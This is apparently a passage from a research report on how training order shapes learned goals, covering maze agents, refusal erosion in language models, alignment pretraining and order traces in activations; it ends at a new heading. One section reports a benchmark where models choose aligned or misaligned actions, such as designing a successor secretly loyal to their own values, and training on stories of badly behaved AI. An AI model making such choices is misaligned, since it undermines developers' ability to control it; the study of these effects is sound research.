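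Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences using only the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The model treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Let φ be a list of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. Let w be the ten latent numbers that training changes. A table S with ten rows and ten columns, the saliency matrix, converts w into feature values, so the object's value is

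v = φ · Sw.

If the agent can choose between objects with values v₁ and v₂, the model predicts that it will reach the first, the second, or neither with probabilities proportional to e^v₁, e^v₂, and 1. The Elo formula is the same kind of rule on a different scale.

In the simulated training, the agent faces a single goal with value v and reaches it with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). Each step changes w so as to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of randomness that is highest when p is one half, and τ sets how much randomness counts. Without this term, the value of the goal would keep growing for as long as training lasted. The gradient with respect to w is

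(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The gradient becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the value of the goal to that level and then stops. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, which puts the equilibrium at about 1.43 and the probability of reaching the goal at about 81%.

Throughout a stage, every step changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ. This determines how much each feature gains. If v₀ is the goal's value at the start of the stage, then by the end the feature values have changed by

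(1/τ − v₀) × Kφ / (φ · Kφ), with K = SSᵀ.

The numbers on the diagonal of K measure how fast each feature gains value, and the others measure how much training on one feature spills over to another. If there is no spillover, the formula divides the goal's missing value among its features in proportion to their salience.

Suppose the equilibrium value is 1, all features start at 0, and the cross has a salience of 2, while red and the diamond each have a salience of 1. Training on a red cross then adds 2/3 to the cross and 1/3 to red. If training on a red diamond follows, the red diamond starts at 1/3 because it is red. Red and the diamond split the remaining 2/3 equally, which raises red to 2/3 and the diamond to 1/3. The same calculation applies to the other order.

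| Training | Cross | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Most of the findings about the real agents appear in this table. The cross stays at 2/3 throughout the red diamond stage because no update in that stage affects it. Red ends up higher than after either stage alone. If the red diamond came first, the cross gains only 1/3, half of what it gains without earlier training. Like the linear learners earlier, each two-stage agent prefers the shape it trained on first. If the second goal had been a blue diamond, the two stages would have changed different features, and the order would not have mattered.

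Brown and Young point out that the calculation is close to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. They add a way to measure the saliences. They adjusted 57 numbers (the 55 entries of S that may differ from zero, τ, and a common starting value for w) until the simulated preferences matched the observed ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these numbers.

In the fitted version, the cross has a salience of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5. This fits the case of the red diamond, where colour had more influence than shape. Some of the spillovers are less intuitive. Training on diamonds makes circles more attractive but has almost no effect on hollow diamonds, and training on crosses makes rings less attractive. At 16 pixels across, a solid diamond may well look more like a disc than like a hollow diamond. The researchers chose names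 such as "diamond", and the network may not necessarily divide up the objects in the same way.

The fitted model also predicts the size of the order effect. If each stage runs to equilibrium, the agent trained on the red cross and then on the red diamond should choose a blue cross over a blue diamond in about 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either. For the reverse order, the figure is about 39%, so for this pair of goals, reversing the stages should also reverse the preference.

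### How much does order add to the prediction?

Brown and Young compared their model with the two alternatives, one that ignores the order of the stages and a memoryless one that uses only the last goal. They fitted each model separately and measured its loss, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of reaching the first object, the second or neither match the observed frequencies exactly. If an agent reaches the first object in 60% of episodes, the second in 20% and neither in 20%, a prediction of one third each has a loss of 0.148, and a prediction of 50%, 25% and 25% has a loss of 0.020.

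| Version | Loss when fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Order ignored | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal guesses | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

In the first column, knowing the earlier goals helps much more than knowing their order. Including all stages instead of only the last lowers the loss by 0.0507, and adding the order lowers it by only another 0.0021. Even the best set of Elo-style scores, fitted directly to each agent's choices, has a loss of 0.0921. The full model covers 79% of the distance from equal guesses to that floor, the version without order 78%, and the memoryless version 59%.

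Other measures show the same pattern. The full model correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% when order is left out and 77.3% when only the last stage is used. When the researchers fitted the models to three quarters of the agents and tested them on the rest, the loss was 0.1532 with order and 0.1554 without it. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, but both versions were tested on the same groups of agents, so the comparison is somewhat more sensitive than the errors suggest.

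The difference in the first column understates how much order matters for these agents, because it averages over many cases where order has little or no effect. Some agents were trained in only one stage, so they have no order. Others had two goals with no feature in common, and for these neither the observations nor the model shows a strong effect. The average also covers hundreds of test pairs per agent, many of which involve none of the features whose values depend on order, so a reversal of preference between crosses and diamonds can disappear almost completely.

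The version without order also had 57 adjustable parameters of its own. Fitting them could partly compensate for the lack of order, for example by producing saliences that suit the average of the two orders.

The second column removes this last advantage, because Brown and Young fitted the models only to agents trained on a single goal and then predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. The three versions differ only in how they treat a second stage, so they should have arrived at the same fitted numbers. Adding the first goal now lowers the loss by 0.0626, and adding the order lowers it by another 0.0167. Order accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement, compared with 4% in the first column.

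Even this figure does not isolate the effect of reversing the stages, because some of the improvement may come from treating the training as sequential, whichever stage came first. In the worked example, red ends at 2/3 in both orders but would end at 0.6 if the agent learned both goals together. A model that simulates the stages one after the other therefore predicts red's final value correctly, and a model that merges them does not, even though reversing the stages leaves that value unchanged.

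Brown and Young similarly conclude that ordering effects are real but explain a relatively small part of the variation in preferences, and they add that their model may not yet capture these effects fully. That caveat seems right, because in the model one stage can influence another only through shared or similar features. If early training changed how an agent explores, or made its network slower to learn anything new, the model would not capture the effect, which would then appear in the comparison of losses as unexplained variation instead of as an effect of order. A more direct test would compare the observed and predicted changes in preferences for each pair of agents trained in opposite orders.

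The model's success matters at least as much to the broader debate as the size of the order effect. With 57 parameters fitted to agents that had trained on one goal, the model predicted a good deal about agents that had trained on two. It would have failed if small accidents of training had decided what the agents pursued. This is roughly the result shard theorists hoped for. Brown and Young call the agents' values path dependent, meaning that they depend on the whole sequence of training, which is compatible with low path dependence as Hubinger uses the term.

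### Goals that change with the situation

A preference score gives each object the same value wherever it appears. Suppose an agent goes to any cross within a few steps but otherwise looks for diamonds. Because Brown and Young place objects at random, their scores would average over near and far objects, and crosses and diamonds would each get a middling score. The agent would seem to have two weak preferences, when it actually has two strong ones and follows one or the other depending on whether a cross is nearby.

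An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), found a somewhat similar agent in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network controls a simulated mouse that was rewarded for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of cells at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

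The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, and tried to predict which one the mouse would take. Guessing the cheese every time was right 71.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when they based the prediction on the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, the number of steps between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, so the mouse seemed to respond to how near the cheese was in a straight line as well as to the length of the route.

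Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each in different circumstances. The statistics support this only in part, since the three distances removed less than two fifths of the wrong guesses. But the set-up makes a single goal unlikely. In training, going to the exact corner would often have missed the cheese, so the agent must have learned more than "go to the corner". And an agent that only wanted cheese would not have walked past it in the tests.

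The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network responded to the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of 32,768 activation values was often enough to send the mouse towards a spot the researchers had chosen, though this didn't work for some spots. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also guide the mouse to the cheese.

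This kind of evidence could reveal effects of training order that test scores miss. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross may have parts that still respond to diamonds but rarely affect its choices in the test mazes. Its scores would then make the first stage look less important than it is. Internal evidence can also be ambiguous, however. A channel that responds to the cheese may only record where the cheese is, and changing it would redirect the mouse regardless of why the mouse seeks cheese. A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied how a network selects one of several targets, using a game in which an agent must collect keys and open locks before it can reach a gem.

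### One run for each sequence

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many sequences of goals make up for this, because each finding averages over agents that differ only in which colours and shapes they met. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, but a weaker one of the individual cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed can switch an agent's preference between colour and shape, so another agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross might value crosses more than this one did. Averaging would also not remove a peculiarity shared by all the agents, such as one that came from the same initial weights.

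All the agents used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm, in the same kind of maze. The researchers suggest testing other methods, such as Q-learning. No agent was trained in more than two stages, so the study can't show whether a goal's influence would survive training on five or ten later goals. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values suits objects made of a colour and a shape, but it may fail for goals that don't divide neatly into features.

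The study compares stages of three million steps and has no control in which agents train on the two goals interleaved. The version of the model that ignores order is not such a control, because it only changes how predictions are calculated. Agents trained on the same goals in opposite orders also got no shared training afterward, so it is unknown how long the difference between them would last.

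The model predicts that the order effect would fade with repeated training. In the worked example, repeating both stages once more in the same order would remove five sixths of the preference between crosses and diamonds, whichever stage came first. With further repetition, both agents would approach the same values, 0.4 for each shape and 0.6 for red, as the linear learners did earlier. Brown and Young also mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals. If agents trained in opposite orders still had different preferences after long practice on a mixture of red crosses and red diamonds, the model could not explain the difference.

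## Changing when language models see the same data

Maze agents train quickly enough for researchers to run whole stages in both orders. Pretraining a language model costs far more, so researchers usually start from a partly trained model, change a small part of the data it trains on next, and keep the rest of the pipeline the same. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports probably the cleanest swap of this kind. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same two blocks of text in opposite orders, then measured how much of the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests remained after later training.

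### The same two blocks in opposite orders

Lu and colleagues started from a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. It had been trained on roughly 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single source. Two of the sources were FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, collections of web text filtered in different ways. The other four were mathematical text, synthetic educational text, "normative" text about how AI systems ought to behave, and safety text, which presents harmful requests together with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, on 100,000 examples that included some refusals, and the same DPO, on 60,000 pairs of answers.

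The DPO pairs reward helpfulness, and training on them weakens refusal as a side effect. Refusal erosion measures the loss:

E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO),

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses 90% of them after SFT and 60% after DPO has an erosion of 30 points. Final refusal rates alone would not separate how much refusal a model started with from how much it lost. The researchers count an answer as a refusal if one of ten set phrases, such as "I cannot", appears near its beginning. A trained classifier agreed with this rule on 97–99% of answers.

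After SFT, the FineWeb-Edu copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. Their scores for general ability and instruction following also differed by only about a point. DPO then lowered the refusal rate of the FineWeb-Edu copy by 32.2 points, to about 57%, and that of the safety-text copy by 24.0 points, to about 64%. The safety-text copy therefore ended up refusing more often despite starting slightly lower, which nobody could have predicted from the usual tests after SFT.

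The two copies in this first comparison were trained on different text, so it shows history dependence but doesn't isolate the effect of order. To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same 500 million tokens of DCLM text and 500 million tokens of safety text, with the safety text last for one copy and first for the other. The table gives the erosion in percentage points on three standard sets of harmful requests.

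| Text read just before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu text only | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text only | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| DCLM text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then DCLM text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

Refusal fell 15 points less on average in the copy trained on the safety text last than in the copy trained on it first. This order effect is nearly twice as large as the 8.2-point difference between web text and safety text in the first comparison. The safety text seems to have given no protection when it came first. Refusal fell about as much in that copy as in the one trained only on web text, and it fell more on BeaverTails.

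In the mazes, values from the first stage often survived the second, and the shape that came first had the advantage. Here the second block apparently erased most of what the first had contributed, and the two copies behaved almost as if only their most recent training mattered. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between the copies remained after SFT, which came after both blocks.

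Each figure averages three seeds, but these repeat only the SFT, DPO and evaluation, not the training on the two blocks. In the first comparison, the average erosion varied by less than a point between seeds, so a 15-point gap is far larger than this noise. However, in Yang and Park's small networks, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, and nobody has measured the pretraining seed's effect here. The experiment also has no control that interleaves the two blocks, so we can't tell how much of the gap arises because late safety text protects the model and how much because late web text damages it.

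The swap reordered only the last 2% of the model's training data before SFT. That is a much smaller change than reversing two whole stages of maze training, so it comes closer to testing high path dependence. But it still moved a contiguous block of 500 million tokens, and further experiments suggest that block size matters.

### Other training methods and smaller blocks

In these further experiments, the researchers compared web text with safety text and did not reverse any blocks. The results therefore show how general the history dependence is, but give only indirect evidence of how general the order effect might be.

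One experiment replaced DPO with reinforcement learning and rewarded the models for correctly stating the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes a model answer each problem several times and strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. None of the problems involved a harmful request, so the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged refusal.

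The difference also appeared in Pythia-1B, a model from a separate family, where DPO removed 25.3 points from the web-text copy and 10.5 from the safety-text copy. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two copies already differed by almost five points after SFT.

The protection was weaker when the block made up a smaller share of all the text the model had been trained on. Lu and colleagues define protection as the erosion of the web-text copy minus that of the safety-text copy. With a block of 500 million tokens, protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 9.1 is higher than the earlier 8.2 because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points over three seeds, which gives a standard error of about 2.6, so the true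 value may be zero.

A model trained on 4 trillion tokens differs in other ways from one trained on 49 billion. For instance, it refused nearly every AdvBench request even after DPO, so any protection would have been hidden. The researchers therefore also kept the early starting point and shrank the block. The protection was still clear at 50 million tokens, or about 0.1% of the earlier training data, but had almost gone at 5 million. In these experiments, the difference between the two models being compared depended on the size of the block, whereas even a very small block could have separated them if training were highly path dependent in this respect.

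### Does refusal count as a goal?

Refusal does not fit the behavioural definition of a learned goal well, because that definition concerns choices that training left open. SFT had directly trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and the test requests were similar to those in training. A model that stops refusing is more like one that has forgotten a skill than one that has acquired a new goal.

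One could reply that, at least in the arithmetic experiments, the later training allowed more than one outcome, and the two copies ended up with different ones. Perhaps the safety text had given one copy a stronger aversion to causing harm. If so, that copy should keep refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the aversion should also affect its other choices.

The evidence for this is weak. On OR-Bench's harmless or borderline requests, which models tend to refuse needlessly, the safety-text copy kept 13.5 points more of its refusal rate than the web-text copy did. On the benchmark's toxic requests, the advantage was 11.3 points. The safety text therefore preserved needless refusals at least as well as justified ones. The two copies' answers also differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The Pythia models are a partial exception. After DPO,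 the safety-text copy refused about 10 points more of the harmful requests, while the two copies refused harmless ones almost equally often.

The results for the other texts also count against a simple explanation based on values. The normative text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The synthetic educational text was unrelated to safety, yet after DPO the copy trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the copy trained on the safety text.

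In an appendix, Lu and colleagues tested for wider changes. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, by the probability of each answer as plain text, by its probability in a chat format, and by what the model wrote when asked. The ranking of the copies changed with the method. Answers to questions about personality and values showed no consistent direction either. The researchers conclude that the effect is specific to how well refusal survives, not a broad shift in values.

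So the swap gives good evidence that order can change how durable a trained behaviour is, but little evidence about goals. A test of goals would have the two copies choose between options that don't include refusing, such as a more harmful and a less harmful way to complete a task.

### The same data earlier or later

Safety text protected models' refusals only when it came last, but early exposure worked better in a study of ordinary knowledge. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry, which made them forget some of the music. In the most relevant experiment, every model trained on the music texts exactly once. The researchers varied only how much of the music text they mixed into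 the web text during pretraining and how much they saved for a separate stage afterwards.

Models that had seen more of the music texts during pretraining were worse at predicting such texts just before the chemistry stage, but better after it. Saving all of the music for the separate stage gave the best results before the chemistry stage, but the best results at the end came from including at least part of it in pretraining.

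Each model read the same music texts the same number of times, so this is an order effect. However, the design changed both when the models read the music and how concentrated it was, because the early texts were spread thinly among web text while the later ones formed a solid block. A model that read a solid block of music at the start of pretraining might well forget it. The outcome was also a loss on text, which doesn't measure what a model would choose.

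Feng and colleagues explain their result with a network of two linear layers, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a and b. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. If both are zero after pretraining, neither can change, so later training can't build that feature.

Early exposure to music creates some features that only music texts activate. The separate music stage can then strengthen these features, and training on chemistry doesn't change them because chemistry texts never activate them. Without early exposure, the music stage adjusts features that music shares with other kinds of text, and the chemistry stage changes those features again.

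In a real network, the weights behind an unused feature are more likely to be tiny than exactly zero, so the feature would grow slowly rather than not at all. Suppose a and b start equal, the target strength is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². With very small steps, weights that start at 0.0001 take four times as long to reach half the target strength as weights that start at 0.1. A short stage may therefore end before the slower feature has grown. In the linear learners earlier in the report, by contrast, past training changed how much a later stage had left to correct but not which weights it could move.

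The results on music and on refusal are compatible because the experiments differed in when models saw the data and in what was measured. Feng and colleagues spread the early material through pretraining and measured how well models kept what that material had taught. The refusal experiment placed both blocks near the end of pretraining and measured how well each model kept something SFT taught it afterwards. Neither result supports a general rule that early data or late data has the most lasting influence.

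Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger practical conclusion in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, that developers should introduce specialised data as early as possible. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, some with a small share of text from a specialised field and some without, then fine-tuned all of them on that text. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry.

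Most of this is history dependence, because the total exposure differed. When 5% of the pretraining tokens came from a collection of 300 million tokens, a model went through the collection about 33 times before fine-tuning began. The researchers let the other models repeat the special text during fine-tuning for as long as this improved results on held-out text, but the results began to get worse after about five passes. Mixing general text back into the fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference either. So extra repetition at the end is a poor substitute for early exposure, although the experiment doesn't show what timing alone would do.

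One of their comparisons does hold the amount of music roughly equal, and late exposure worked better. With only 30 million tokens of music available, models did better when music made up 1% of the last 20 billion pretraining tokens than when it was mixed in from the start at any of the shares tested. One of those shares was 0.1% of all 200 billion tokens. Either way, the model saw 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection. Baek and colleagues attribute the advantage to overfitting, because early mixing tends to repeat a small collection too often. But that can't fully explain a difference between two models that had repeated the music equally often before fine-tuning.

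Results on the timing of safety data are also mixed. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material from the start, after 20% of pretraining, or after 60%. The material included refusals and rewritten versions of harmful passages that explained the danger. Until it was introduced, the models were trained only on text that a filter had marked as safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

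The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model would later be used. With ordinary text generation, the models first trained on safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest at the end of pretraining, and the model never trained on it was the least safe. When answers were instead chosen by a search procedure, introducing the data early worked best. The researchers had put a marker into harmful passages in the training text, and the search dropped any answer in which that marker was likely to come next.

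Models that started later also saw less safety material, so the results don't isolate the effect of order. A model that starts after 60% of training sees the material for only the remaining 40%. Still, the results rule out the idea that more safety text always makes a model safer. Either the timing mattered or the largest amount was too much, and Sam and colleagues would need to hold the amount constant to tell which.

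### Different earlier text before the same later training

The work that comes closest to measuring goals in language models changes the content of their early training data as well as its timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems in pretraining text affect how a model behaves when someone addresses it as an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic articles, stories and research papers that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the text.

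The test consists of 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model must design its own successor, and can make it either faithful to the goals in the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Before any post-training, the model trained without synthetic text chose the misaligned action in 45% of the main questions, compared with 51% for the model trained on synthetic text about badly behaved AI and 9% for the model trained on synthetic text about well-behaved AI.

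All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without synthetic text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on synthetic text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one without synthetic text. So early text doesn't simply push the final model towards the behaviour it describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

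These choices look more like a learned goal than refusal does. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the main questions, so the training had nearly supplied those answers. But the researchers kept a second set of 1,503 questions out of the documents. Before post-training, the text about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices on this second set from 40% to 6%, so the preference extended to situations that the documents were not written for.

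The test is still limited. Every question stands alone and has two possible answers, and a model may know which answer people expect of an AI without acting on it in a longer task. Each model was also trained only once, so the error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting each question, not across training runs.

The main comparison shows history dependence, because the models read different texts. A further experiment varied when models read the synthetic text. Some read it throughout, while others read it only during midtraining, a stage of higher-quality text that made up roughly the last 9% of pretraining, or in an extra billion tokens at the very end. After SFT and DPO, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout made 13.2% misaligned choices, and the one that read about it at the very end made 15.2%. But the first model had read about ten times as much synthetic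 text, so the similar results don't show whether timing matters.

The two later placements used the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text, so comparing them comes closer to a test of order, although the placement at the very end also added some ordinary training. Before post-training, later placement tended to have a larger effect, but after SFT and DPO the trend was no longer clear. This comparison would be worth repeating with several pretraining seeds and exactly equal training, because it measures something closer to a goal than the refusal experiments did.

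Those 500 million tokens made up only about 0.09% of the models' training data, close to the share at which the protection of refusal became hard to detect. Yet the models' rate of misaligned choices remained well below the original. One likely reason is that the documents described almost the same situations as the main test, whereas the safety text in the refusal experiments affected the test only through its influence on later training. A small share of text presumably has more influence when it closely matches the behaviour under test.

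*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues, similarly adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on documents describing how its developers want it to behave. According to Lu and colleagues, the study shows that such a stage can affect how a model generalises from later alignment data. This is again history dependence, since a model that skips the documents has read less about the intended behaviour. A test of order would train both models on the same documents and fine-tuning examples, but reverse the two stages for one of them.

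Whether such effects last seems to depend on the training that follows. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from recent work. In one study, training on documents based on a written constitution improved behaviour in tests where the model acts as an agent, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Another found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when developers later trained the model to reason. A third found positive effects in several settings, but weaker ones when the model had to resist active pressure.

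### Traces of order inside a model

Researchers can also look for effects of order inside a network instead of in its answers. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages on facts about famous people. They replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so the model could not rely on what it already knew. Every stage used the same kinds of questions, such as when someone was born, but about different people.

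The researchers recorded the finished model's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer, as it processed questions about these people. They averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto a plane. The points lay almost on a straight line, in exactly the order of training.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict in which of two stages the model learned about a person. On people left out of the probes' training, the probes distinguished the first stage from the last with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages, especially the early ones. The probes did no better than chance when the model had learned all six groups together from the start.

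A stage's position along the line depended mainly on how recently the model had trained on it. When the researchers repeated an earlier stage at the end, its point moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Longer training also moved a stage's point in that direction. Differences in loss or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the pattern.

The trace also persisted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, six times as many passes as each group had originally received. Probes could still tell the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes, then stayed fairly flat. The researchers suggest that training did not remove the distinction because keeping it did not interfere with the task.

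In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney studies much shorter training, mostly a single gradient step on each of two kinds of text. The two-step derivation earlier in the report gives the difference in the weights between the two orders. Sweeney calculates how this difference would change the model's score for every token in its vocabulary and multiplies each change by the model's error on that token. The products add up to the predicted difference in loss, so they show which tokens account for it.

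A few tokens account for most of the effect. For computer code and legal text, nine of the top twenty were digits, perhaps because digits number the items of a list in code and the sections of a legal document. This concentration alone proves little, since random changes to the weights also affect some tokens far more than others. But when Sweeney repeated the calculation with the measured difference between two trained models, 82–99% of the top twenty tokens matched the prediction, compared with 35–49% for random changes of the same size.

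To test whether these tokens cause the difference, Sweeney reduced the weight of ten of them in the training loss by 90%. In one 4-billion-parameter model, this shrank the gap between the two orders by a median of 32%. Doing the same to equally common tokens with scores near zero had almost no effect. However, these were tiny gaps in how well the models predict text.

The method could also be used to tell which of two models was trained in which order, and it was correct in 66 of 72 cases. It needs the original model and samples of both kinds of text. The trace of training order faded quickly with further training on a third kind of text. Among runs that began with the expected trace, the median share remaining was 27% after four updates and 7% after sixteen.

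Sweeney's result is compatible with the persistent trace in the six-stage experiment. He trained for only one step on each text and tracked the difference along a single direction fixed in advance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on each group for five passes and fitted a new probe at every later checkpoint, so they could find the trace even if its direction had changed.

With a probe, researchers can recover information about a model's past from its activations, but neither kind of trace is itself a goal, and the model may not use this information to choose. Two maze agents could carry clear traces of having trained on crosses first or diamonds first and still go to crosses and diamonds equally often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did show that a model can use the trace. After further training to name the stage in which it had learned about an unfamiliar person, their model was right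 about 80% of the time. They suggest that such information might affect how models handle conflicting facts. To connect the trace with goals, researchers would have to change the activations along the "recent" direction and see whether the model's choices between unfamiliar options also change.

Models can also behave differently when the obvious internal measurements are similar. DPO had changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost exactly the same amount, even though one lost much more of its refusal behaviour. A probe for the activation direction that other researchers had linked to refusal did not clearly separate the two copies either.

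## Later fine-tuning that pushes against earlier fine-tuning

In the refusal experiments, DPO weakened refusal only as a side effect of rewarding helpfulness. Researchers can also set two stages against each other on purpose by training a model to behave one way, training it to behave the opposite way, and then checking whether the first stage still affects its choices.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a shopping assistant to recommend the most expensive product, then fine-tunes it to recommend the cheapest, using only questions about electronics in the second stage. The developer then tests it with questions about laptops, which the second stage covered, and holidays, which it didn't. If the assistant recommends cheap laptops but expensive holidays, while a copy that skipped the first stage recommends cheap holidays, the first stage has had a lasting influence.

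The experiment can show that a disposition persists through later training. To show history dependence, meaning that the disposition persists because it was trained first, it would also need a copy of the model trained on the same examples in the reverse order.

### Stances on political questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how language models' stances on political and social topics change during SFT and then during preference optimization. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They defined the model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

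The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. The two datasets produced different stances. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

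Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets using PPO, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point). They report that stances hardly changed, but their figures are more mixed. On abortion, immigration and climate change, support rose by 0.01 to 0.27, depending on the topic and method. The largest rise, for SimPO on climate change, was bigger than the shift Alpaca caused on immigration. Still, most of the changes were small compared with the effect of WildChat.

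DPO on these datasets puts little pressure on the values learned in SFT, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so its effects on whatever the two share roughly cancel. If 520 of 1,000 preferred answers support immigration, and so do 500 of the 1,000 rejected ones, DPO pushes towards support 520 times and away from it 500 times, a net of only 20. Values that barely change during DPO therefore aren't necessarily locked in by SFT.

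A test of this explanation used preference data with a strong contrast. For 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. With DPO, the first version raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. The second version moved the model towards opposition, but not far enough to make that its main stance. SimPO had a smaller effect, and PPO had almost none in either direction. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and the stances moved further when this penalty was weaker.

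So values from SFT can change when later training clearly opposes them and no strong penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version. SFT had replaced some of the pretrained models' stances within a small part of its run, even though pretraining came first and lasted far longer. This would be surprising if values learned early were fixed.

The incomplete shift towards opposition could reflect resistance or simply the starting point. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a stance by ten. A stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, while one that starts at 5% reaches only 34% and remains a minority view. Longer training would show whether the shift stops partway or continues.

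### The same pattern in Gemini

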